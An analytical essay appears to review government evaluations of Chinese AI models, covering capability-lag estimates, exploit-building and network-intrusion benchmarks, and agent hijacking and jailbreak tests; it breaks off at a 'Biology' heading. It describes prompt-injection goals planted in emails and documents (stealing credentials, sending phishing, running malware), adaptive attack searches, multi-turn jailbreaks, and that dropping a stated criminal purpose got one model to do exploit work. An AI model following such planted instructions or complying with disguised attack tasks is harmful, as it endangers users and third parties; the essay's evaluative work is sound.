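V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. On the other six benchmarks, the gap was at most seven points. Critics can fairly object that these three tests account for most of the estimated eight-month lag, and that outsiders cannot inspect the tasks in two of them.

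CAISI lists CTF-Archive as a public benchmark, though some critics have mistakenly called it private as well. CAISI built it from 285 difficult challenges on a platform developed by Arizona State University. In principle, anyone with enough computing power can check V4 Pro's score on it.

The concentration in a few tests also has an innocent explanation. V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored at least 92% on every mathematics benchmark, so those benchmarks provide little evidence about which model is better. In the IRT model, a task that a model has a 50% chance of solving provides more than eight times as much information about its ability as one it has a 97% chance of solving. CAISI gave mathematics a fifth of the nominal weight, but it probably had much less than a fifth of the influence on the final scores. Any sensible method would have to rely on the harder benchmarks to separate these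 models.

Reasonable people could still choose a different set of harder benchmarks. CAISI's main defence is that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and so did not pick tests after seeing the results. This is good practice, and DeepSeek's report offers no comparable assurance. But readers have to take CAISI's claim on trust, since it did not point to a list published beforehand. Fixing the tests in advance also doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing subjects in which it already knows American models do well.

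CAISI's commitment didn't cover how it presented the results either. It criticised DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks with two charts side by side. One showed the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, and the other showed benchmarks CAISI had selected from its own suite, "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". CAISI didn't hide the other results, since the full table appears higher up the same page, but someone who looked only at the charts would not learn that V4 Pro had beaten Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks.

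#### Private tasks and contamination

Private benchmarks keep tasks out of training data, and they also prevent models with internet access from looking up the answers during a test. When CAISI examined records of its Cybench runs, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge with a solution from the internet, and one involving OpenAI's o3. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528, so only the American models' scores on this public benchmark were slightly inflated.

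PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are much less exposed to this, although a limited number of third parties may have seen the "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used.

The PortBench results are weak evidence that Chinese developers trained on the public tests, because some American models' scores dropped by similar amounts. V4 Pro dropped from 74% on SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on PortBench, and GLM-5.2 dropped from 75% to 42%. GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 73% to 41%, and Opus 4.8 fell by 26 points, while GPT-5.5 lost only three. Unless OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark, PortBench probably requires skills that GPT-5.5 has and many other models lack. Private tasks still make CAISI's ranking more trustworthy.

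#### The estimated hacking score

V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an estimate for the whole set, which CAISI made using item response theory (IRT) after running the model on only some of the challenges. This is a legitimate technique. If other models' results show how hard each remaining challenge is, and V4 Pro's own results show how able it is, the IRT formula gives its chance of solving each one. The average of those chances is the estimated score.

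CAISI did not explain why it ran only part of the benchmark, how many challenges it used or how it chose them. It also gave no margin of error for the estimate. It repeated the 32% figure in its July report on GLM-5.2, still marked as an estimate. Even with an error of ten points, V4 Pro would still be behind Opus 4.6. But this benchmark shows the largest gap, and CAISI could have removed the doubt by running the rest of it.

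#### Equal weights

Giving each domain a fifth of the weight is a judgement about what matters. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning benchmark in the table, so it appears to have counted for as much as the three mathematics competitions combined. A government worried about cyberattacks might give hacking more than a fifth, and a company buying a coding assistant might give abstract reasoning no weight.

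Counting every task equally would be worse than CAISI's weighting. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 tasks and the three mathematics benchmarks have a total of 143, so the result would depend on how many questions each benchmark contains. CAISI's weighting is defensible, but CAISI should show how the estimated lag changes under other weights or when it removes one benchmark at a time. If the estimate stayed between seven and nine months, most of the criticism would be much weaker.

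A single ability score also hides differences between models. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench, although both benchmarks test programming. When CAISI fitted a separate score for hacking, it matched GLM-5.2 to a newer American model than it had in the overall comparison.

### Other estimates of the gap

Epoch AI, a research group outside government, also uses IRT to combine many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though the ECI allows some benchmarks to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

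CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to that average, which is some reassurance that the figure does not simply reflect a government office's bias toward the United States.

CAISI's matching method can also be applied to Epoch AI's scores. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). It came out about eight and a half months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro. An eight-month lag for the best Chinese models that spring is therefore plausible, but towards the high end. Epoch's intervals are too wide to rule out a smaller gap.

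Even within one index, the same gap in points can convert to different numbers of months. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, regardless of country. It found an average gap of four months, or eight ECI points, since January 2026. It likened eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. Epoch AI has also calculated that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain would take about seven months. These conversions can differ because scores rise in jumps when companies release new models.

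#### Percentages and user votes

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, reached a very different conclusion, that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". As of March 2026, the top American model led by 2.7% on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. According to The Next Web (2026), Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464.

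Dividing one Elo-style rating by another makes little sense, because the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the same 39 points would become a gap of 8.4% without any change in the models. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time, so Stanford was right that the models were close by this measure. But Arena mostly measures which answers people like, and a visitor may not notice that one model is much better at long programming jobs. Stanford also warned that Arena rankings may partly reflect developers adapting their models to the site.

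Other percentages have the same weakness as a guide to time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%. The downward trend is probably informative, but these percentages are not directly comparable with CAISI's estimate of eight months.

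#### Artificial Analysis and Kimi K3

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, has tended to find a smaller gap than CAISI. Its *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) said that the American lead had already shrunk from more than a year to less than three months. Version 4.1.1 of the company's Intelligence Index combined nine evaluations, of which only GPQA-Diamond also appeared in CAISI's table for V4 Pro.

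The difference between the indexes became important in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up and that Kimi K3 had disproved the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

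The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag on both indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the nearest American models, or 2.9 months behind when measured between trend lines. On the ECI, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the nearest models, or 6.1 months behind between trend lines. The ECI figures could change because they rest on a preliminary score that scaling01 worked out from early results by Epoch and Moonshot.

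The same model was therefore about six weeks or about six months behind, depending on the index and the method. Scaling01 preferred the ECI, mainly because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, whose designers chose the weights by hand. Part of that objection also applies to CAISI's equal weighting. Moonshot's list of benchmarks had a similar slant, since 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

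CAISI has not resolved the disagreement about Kimi K3, because its joint assessment with UK AISI covered only hacking. Running CAISI's full suite on the model would have been particularly useful, because PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 test for the kind of weakness that high scores on public coding benchmarks might hide.

Scaling01 also distinguishes CAISI's estimate, which measures how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese model is now, from the time China will take to match today's best American model. A government planning its defences may care more about the second, and "eight months behind" does not mean that China will catch up in eight months. By extrapolating the trend for Chinese models, scaling01 estimated that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. That is about twice the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3, though the trend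 is fairly short and the estimate has a range of roughly nine to 14 months.

Later estimates differ. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

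## Tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be closer to the American frontier in hacking than in general ability. Its overall scores were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its hacking scores to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Six days later CAISI and UK AISI reported that the newer Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. Both conclusions depend heavily on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on a single piece of software. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones".

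### How ExploitBench works

An exploit takes advantage of a bug to make software do something its makers never intended. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives models 41 tasks that measure how far they can get in building one. Each task uses a real bug in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a version of V8 that still has the bug and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to discover the bug itself. It has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can.

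ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags across five stages, whereas many earlier benchmarks gave only a pass or a fail. The model first has to make V8 run the faulty code, and second, make it misbehave or crash. Third, it has to gain some control inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory, and fourth, extend that control to memory outside the sandbox. In the last stage, it takes over the program and runs code of its own choosing (arbitrary code execution).

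Software does all the marking. It runs each submission three times with fresh random values and gives credit only if it works every time, so a model can't pass by copying a memory address from a published account of the bug. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on fixed addresses, and none earned credit. Automatic marking is particularly useful when a government tests a rival country's models, because it leaves the evaluator little room to be harsh or generous.

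CAISI's score is the percentage of available flags that a model captures, which slightly overstates the ability of weak models. Two of the 16 flags are for reaching the faulty code, and the patch more or less shows where that code is. If all the flags apply to every task, a model could score 12.5% by capturing only those two, and about 31% by also capturing the three for triggering the bug, without gaining any control over V8.

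### GLM-5.2's results

In CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on the hacking puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with 48.4% for Opus 4.8 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.2 was only four months behind, yet it scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench because American models improved abruptly after Opus 4.6. According to UK AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the American frontier as it stood before those jumps. UK AISI warned that this did not predict whether later open-weight models would make the same jumps.

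UK AISI's tests support CAISI's estimate. UK AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a data analyst with little security knowledge might manage to ones for specialists with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. In the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

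UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave the short tasks more weight because it had many of them but only a few networks. Two institutes using different tasks both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure fairly reliable for short tasks.

### Two scores for one model

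GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% in CAISI's report to 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. The Decoder's news report on the assessment, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, gives the second score as 24.4%. If CAISI's margin of 0.9 points is a standard error, like the margins on its charts, and the second score had a similar one, chance alone would produce a gap as large as three points only about one time in fifty.

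A more likely reason is that the institutes combined repeated runs differently. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each task, and for their main results they credited any flag that the model captured at least once. If a model captures a flag in half of its runs, its expected score for that flag is 50% when runs are averaged but 87.5% under the best-of-three rule. GLM-5.2's score would have risen if CAISI had averaged runs in its own report and the joint assessment had used the best of several.

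ExploitBench can also nudge a model that gets stuck or stops early, and CAISI switched nudging on for its GLM-5.2 report. Even if the institutes switched it off for the joint assessment, that probably wouldn't explain the higher score, because nudging slightly helped the older GLM-5.1 in Lee and Brumley's tests. The institutes could explain the difference by publishing how many times they ran each task and how they combined the results.

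Until then, scores from the two reports are not directly comparable. GLM-5.2 scored about an eighth lower in CAISI's report than in the joint assessment. A similar reduction would lower Kimi K3's score from 32% in the joint assessment to about 28%. That would put it clearly behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, rather than fairly close to Opus 4.8's 38.1% in CAISI's report.

### Kimi K3's results

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment a week after Moonshot AI released the model.

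| | ExploitBench score | Tasks with arbitrary code execution | Average step reached in "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| Strongest US models (average) | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |

The institutes did not name the American models behind these averages, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. They probably included some newer than Mythos Preview, since 76% is far above the 57.2% that Mythos Preview had scored in CAISI's report. The omission is a weakness because readers can see that Kimi K3 was far behind but can't work out by how many months.

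#### The simulated network

"The Last Ones" has about 20 computers in four sections. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model starts with access to the network and must reach a protected internal database and copy sensitive data from it. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

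The 32 steps are checkpoints that vary in difficulty. According to TechInformed, the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 has therefore probably done less than half the work.

Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two most reliable American models had finished it in six and seven attempts out of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

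The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers had also built in a route to the database. Kimi K3 could fail nine times without consequence, whereas a real intruder in a company's network would risk discovery on every attempt. The institutes concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it to and gave it access.

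These omissions matter less when comparing models, because every model had the same easy conditions. But stealth would not raise a model's score, so the ranking could change on a network with defenders.

In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley did not test whether a model could turn its exploit into a usable weapon, or whether the exploit would still work on a slightly different version of V8. An exploit that succeeds on ExploitBench would therefore need more work before it could be used to attack the public.

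#### The overall hacking score

The institutes also gave Kimi K3 an overall hacking score, using the same kind of statistical model as CAISI's general capability estimate. The margin of error was wider than for the other models because Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models had also attempted different kinds of hacking tasks. With only 41 tasks, a few lucky or unlucky results can shift the estimate noticeably.

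Even a wide margin may not account for the possibility that skill at building exploits is a poor measure of general hacking ability. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but five points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond. An overall score based on either test alone would have been misleading about at least one of the two models.

The error might well make Kimi K3 look weaker than it is. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 17 points on ExploitBench but by only nine on CTF-Archive-Diamond. If Kimi K3 had a similar profile, an estimate based on ExploitBench alone would overstate how far it trails the American models. The institutes were right to call the assessment preliminary.

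### What a joint test adds

The British government's institute also put its name to the results, which makes it harder to argue that CAISI invented or exaggerated the gap for political reasons. The main benchmark came from a university, and Lee and Brumley published the code, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat that part of the work.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official, argues for more assessments of this kind because they would make restrictions on Chinese models harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism. It also calls on the United States to "go on offense" against Chinese developers. So a joint test could be scientifically sound and still be useful to people whose main aim is competition.

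The two institutes were not fully independent of each other, though. They worked as one team on this assessment and did not say which of them ran which test. CAISI runs its agent tests with UK AISI's software, and "The Last Ones" is one of the networks UK AISI uses in its own evaluations. If something in the set-up held Kimi K3 back, the involvement of a second institute would not reveal it. Both institutes also needed the American developers to provide models with the outer safeguards switched off. Even Lee and Brumley could test Mythos Preview only through an agreement with Anthropic.

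UK AISI's separate study of GLM-5.2 is better evidence that CAISI's results are sound, because it used different tasks. Lee and Brumley tested three earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. None of them ever got control outside V8's sandbox, which is also consistent with CAISI's results.

The security firm Irregular has since tested GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model. In October 2026 Irregular found that the model could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

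### After the weights came out

Neither institute seems to have published the full assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI had planned. When they updated their joint page on 12 August, the overall score still came from ExploitBench alone.

UK AISI did publish results for the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 8 December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new networks with stronger security. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that on a small network with antivirus software and other basic protections, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 two. Neither could break into the hardest network, which had no known weaknesses, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run.

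Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so UK AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. UK AISI had asked in July whether open-weight models would reproduce the spring's jumps, and by the autumn one had done so, at least in attacks on simulated networks.

### The distillation explanation

Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on hacking tests, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so if Moonshot did collect Fable's answers, it would have gotten many about programming and general knowledge but few about building exploits.

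The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claimed more broadly in November that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". That claim is about Chinese progress in general, so it doesn't explain why Kimi K3 did badly on one kind of test.

The Decoder's explanation is plausible, but the joint assessment provides little support for it. The institutes measured what Kimi K3 could do and did not investigate how Moonshot had trained it. Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution, but most models were bad at this, including ones that nobody accuses of copying Claude. In Lee and Brumley's tests that spring, the public versions of Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never achieved it, and GPT-5.5 did so on one bug, using OpenAI's own agent software.

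Kimi K3.1 Pro makes the explanation a little less convincing. Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from that model's training but kept its general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). If so, a model can become good at attacking networks without studying many examples of hacking. But UK AISI did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro on exploit development, where Kimi K3 fell furthest behind. Running ExploitBench on the new model would show whether the weakness remains.

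## Tests of hijacking resistance and refusal of harmful requests

DeepSeek's worst results in the 2025 evaluation were in security. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The two gaps probably have different causes, because the American open-weight model gpt-oss was nearly as easy to hijack as R1-0528, but other evidence suggests it is much harder to jailbreak.

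### Hijacking in the 2025 evaluation

CAISI adapted AgentDojo, a public hijacking test from researchers at ETH Zurich. By January 2025, staff had added more damaging goals for the attacker, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes. The new goals included running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user had a meeting with.

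*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the DeepSeek results for each goal. The last row is the simple average of the other three.

| Attacker's goal | R1-0528 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 and Opus 4 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send out login credentials | 37% | 27% | 4% |
| Send phishing emails | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| Download or run malware | 49% | 28% | 4% |
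| Average | 45% | 34% | 4% |

The unrounded averages are 44.7% for R1-0528 and 3.7% for the two frontier models, which gives the factor of 12. By the same calculation, gpt-oss was about nine times as likely to be hijacked as GPT-5 and Opus 4. R1-0528 was only 1.3 times as likely to be hijacked as gpt-oss, and the two tied on phishing.

The gap between an American open-weight model and the American frontier is therefore about three quarters as large as the gap for DeepSeek's model. Most of the danger CAISI measured comes with choosing any open-weight model of that period, whichever country it comes from. DeepSeek's model still did worse than the American open-weight model on two of the three goals, and much worse on malware.

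CAISI tested only one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, so the results can't show why open-weight models did badly. These models may lack protection that a provider adds around a closed model, or gpt-oss may have had less training against hijacking than OpenAI's flagship. Testing a few more American open-weight models would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

The percentages count attempts, so CAISI recorded a hijacking when an agent tried to send a password but its email tool failed. This is a sensible way to measure how readily a model follows an attacker's instructions, but it overstates how often a user would have been harmed.

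#### Fixed attacks and adapted ones

According to Matsuoka, CAISI did not adapt its attacks to each model in the 2025 evaluation. This is surprising, because its own staff had shown in January how much a fixed set of attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking, and the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. They then worked with UK AISI to write new attacks for that model, developing them on some user tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time.

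An American frontier model thus went from looking fairly safe to failing four times out of five. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are newer and may be more resistant, but their 4% failure rate is probably a poor guide to how they would fare against an attacker who had studied them.

Adapted attacks would probably also shrink the factor of 12, because R1-0528's rate could only slightly more than double before reaching 100%, while the American models' 4% could grow by a much larger factor. If the best adapted attack had succeeded 81% of the time against the American models, as it did against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's model could have been at most 1.2 times as likely to obey.

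Attacks are also more likely to succeed when repeated. When CAISI tried five attacks 25 times each in January, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The second figure matters more when an attacker can send a target 25 emails at no cost.

DeepSeek's model is still unsafe to connect to a real inbox, because as an agent it obeys a stock attack nearly half the time, and an attacker needs no skill to exploit that. But the "12 times" figure compares models only against unskilled attackers.

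#### A public competition

A competition in which people attacked the same models provides a check on the ranking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Three of its authors work at CAISI, and others work at UK AISI and several American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

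Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and also conceal it in its final reply to the user. The organisers hid the models' names so that nobody could deliberately target a Chinese one. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The success rate was 5.4% against DeepSeek V3.1, 2.0% against GPT-5 and 0.5% against Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%.

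DeepSeek V3.1 was 11 times as vulnerable as the best American model, less than three times as vulnerable as GPT-5, and less vulnerable than Google's leading model. CAISI took all its American reference models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That choice fairly represents the best available security, but the results don't support a general claim that American models resist hijacking and Chinese ones do not.

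The competition did not test every model under the same conditions. Participants could switch freely between models, so some models may have faced more skilled attackers than others. The organisers turned off written reasoning for most models, including DeepSeek's, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences could easily move a model a place or two in the ranking, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

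CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks which beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way around. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against a well-defended American agent and reuse it unchanged on a less robust one.

CAISI has also attacked a complete American product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, with the developer's cooperation. The agent can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two security holes in it. CAISI first thought they were useless to an attacker, then found a way to exploit them by adding a hijacking attack. Under certain conditions, the combination could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. This work covered the software around the model as well as the model, so nobody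 can find holes like these in DeepSeek's or Z.ai's products by downloading only the model weights.

### Jailbreaks in the 2025 evaluation

In the jailbreak test, CAISI sent the models harmful requests with publicly known jailbreaks. TechRepublic reported that DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers on phishing, malware and other forbidden subjects in 95–100% of cases, while American models did so in 5–12%. NIST's figure of 94% for R1-0528 is slightly below the range TechRepublic gave for DeepSeek, perhaps because the two cover different models or groups of requests.

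Eric Hartford, a developer who makes "uncensored" language models, objected to the comparison in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak but attributed this to a smaller budget for safety training. He complained that CAISI had left out other open-weight models, such as Llama and Mistral, and older American models. He also called gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of OpenAI's open-weight model, "hilariously easy to jailbreak".

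Later tests by others give him mixed support. *aiXamine* (2026) tested many models against three kinds of jailbreak, of which only PAIR is adaptive, and scored their resistance out of 100. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer's country | Open-weight? | Overall score | Score against PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | China | Yes | 99 | 99 |
| Claude 4.5 | US | No | 98 | 96 |
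| gpt-oss-120b | US | Yes | 92 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | US | No | 90 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 | US | No | 70 | 20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Yes | 52 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | US | No | 51 | 5 |

Hartford was wrong about gpt-oss-120b, at least for these attacks, which it resisted slightly better than GPT-5 did. That fits CAISI's own results. NIST counted gpt-oss among its American reference models, and if the 5–12% range covers all of them, gpt-oss answered at most 12% of jailbroken requests. Being open-weight therefore doesn't explain why DeepSeek's model complied so often. Being Chinese doesn't explain it either, because Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did best.

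Hartford's argument was stronger when R1 was compared with older American models. R1 scored about the same on resistance to jailbreaks as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. This supports his explanation that DeepSeek had put less work into safety training, though it doesn't make R1 any safer to use.

Cisco's security researchers made the comparison with Llama and Mistral in November 2025. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of OpenAI's model, and found serious weaknesses across the group. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages, so a model that refuses a single harmful request may still comply if the user persists. Hartford was right that the problem extends well beyond DeepSeek.

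### How CAISI improved the hijacking test

For GLM-5.2, CAISI used its own private test, HijackEval. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI plants attacks in each of these three kinds of data to try to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks, which gives 12 combinations.

CAISI started with 31 attacks that anyone could find online. For each model and each combination, it tried the attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the most successful one, and measured how well it worked on a separate set. A real attacker would also test attacks first and then use the one that worked best.

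Measuring the chosen attack on the separate set of scenarios avoids overstating its success rate. Suppose 31 attacks each have a true success rate of 5%, and an evaluator tries all of them on the same 20 scenarios. The best one will usually succeed at least three times by luck, for a score of 15% or more.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The drop from R1-0528's 45% hijacking rate in 2025 doesn't measure how much Chinese models improved, because the tests and the developers differ. Z.ai could also have trained GLM-5.2 on these attacks, since they were public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had likewise done well against known attacks before CAISI wrote new ones for it.

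CAISI therefore added a second test, in which software searched for attacks suited to each model. The software tried one attack at a time, and after each attempt CAISI recorded how well the best attack so far worked. CAISI repeated the search five times per model. The attacks took longer to work against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but not as long as against the American closed-weight models.

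This is much better evidence than the 2025 test, because a model can't pass by recognising a few well-known attacks. Its main limit is that CAISI ran the search for only one malicious task and one route. A model that is good at ignoring instructions in emails might still obey them in documents. CAISI was suitably cautious, writing that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

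The search may also make open-weight models look more resistant to attack than they are. Someone planning to attack agents that run on GLM-5.2 can download the model and practise for as long as they like without anyone noticing. They can also use the weights to calculate which changes to an attack make the model more likely to obey. An attacker practising on GPT-5.5 has to send every attempt through a service whose operator might notice.

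### Malicious questions, exploit writing and biology

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 refuses harmful requests about hacking and biology. The main hacking test had 30 requests on topics such as planning attacks, writing exploits, carrying out sabotage and getting past security software. Defenders ask about many of the same things, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

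CAISI first gave each model the harmful requests without a jailbreak, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Other AI models graded whether each answer fully complied. A second measure counted how many of the keywords expected in a useful answer appeared. This catches cases where a model agrees to help but produces nothing of substance.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both ways, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, possibly because jailbreaks often embed a request in elaborate instructions. Following those instructions may make a model worse at the task itself.

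Small differences in this test may not mean much, because with 30 requests a single answer changes the score by more than three percentage points. Each request was also a single message, and Cisco's results suggest that the models would answer more often in longer conversations.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, found something similar in other Chinese models in October. Across all the systems it tested, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11% to 19%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without them, as did Google's Gemma 4. For gpt-oss-120b, the share rose by 3.3 percentage points. These figures measure only the change caused by jailbreaks, so a model that readily answers harmful questions when asked plainly could also show a decrease.

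#### Exploit tasks

CAISI got a very different result when it gave GLM-5.2 tasks instead of questions. On ten ExploitBench tasks, it counted how many of the 300 permitted messages a model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused one task in five would still refuse none of the ten about 11% of the time. But GLM-5.2 clearly accepts this kind of work most of the time, even though it had refused most of the malicious questions.

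The most likely explanation is that Z.ai trained the model to react to stated intentions. The 30 malicious questions stated a criminal purpose, which the exploit tasks left out. Leaving it out may therefore work better on GLM-5.2 than any of the 30 jailbreaks. Since a real criminal has no reason to state a purpose, the low compliance rate on the malicious questions is weak evidence of how well the model would hinder a competent attacker.

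Kimi K3 behaved similarly. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the simulated company network. They did not report how it responded to openly malicious questions, so it isn't clear whether K3, like GLM-5.2, handles those differently from the exploit and network tasks.

#### Biology

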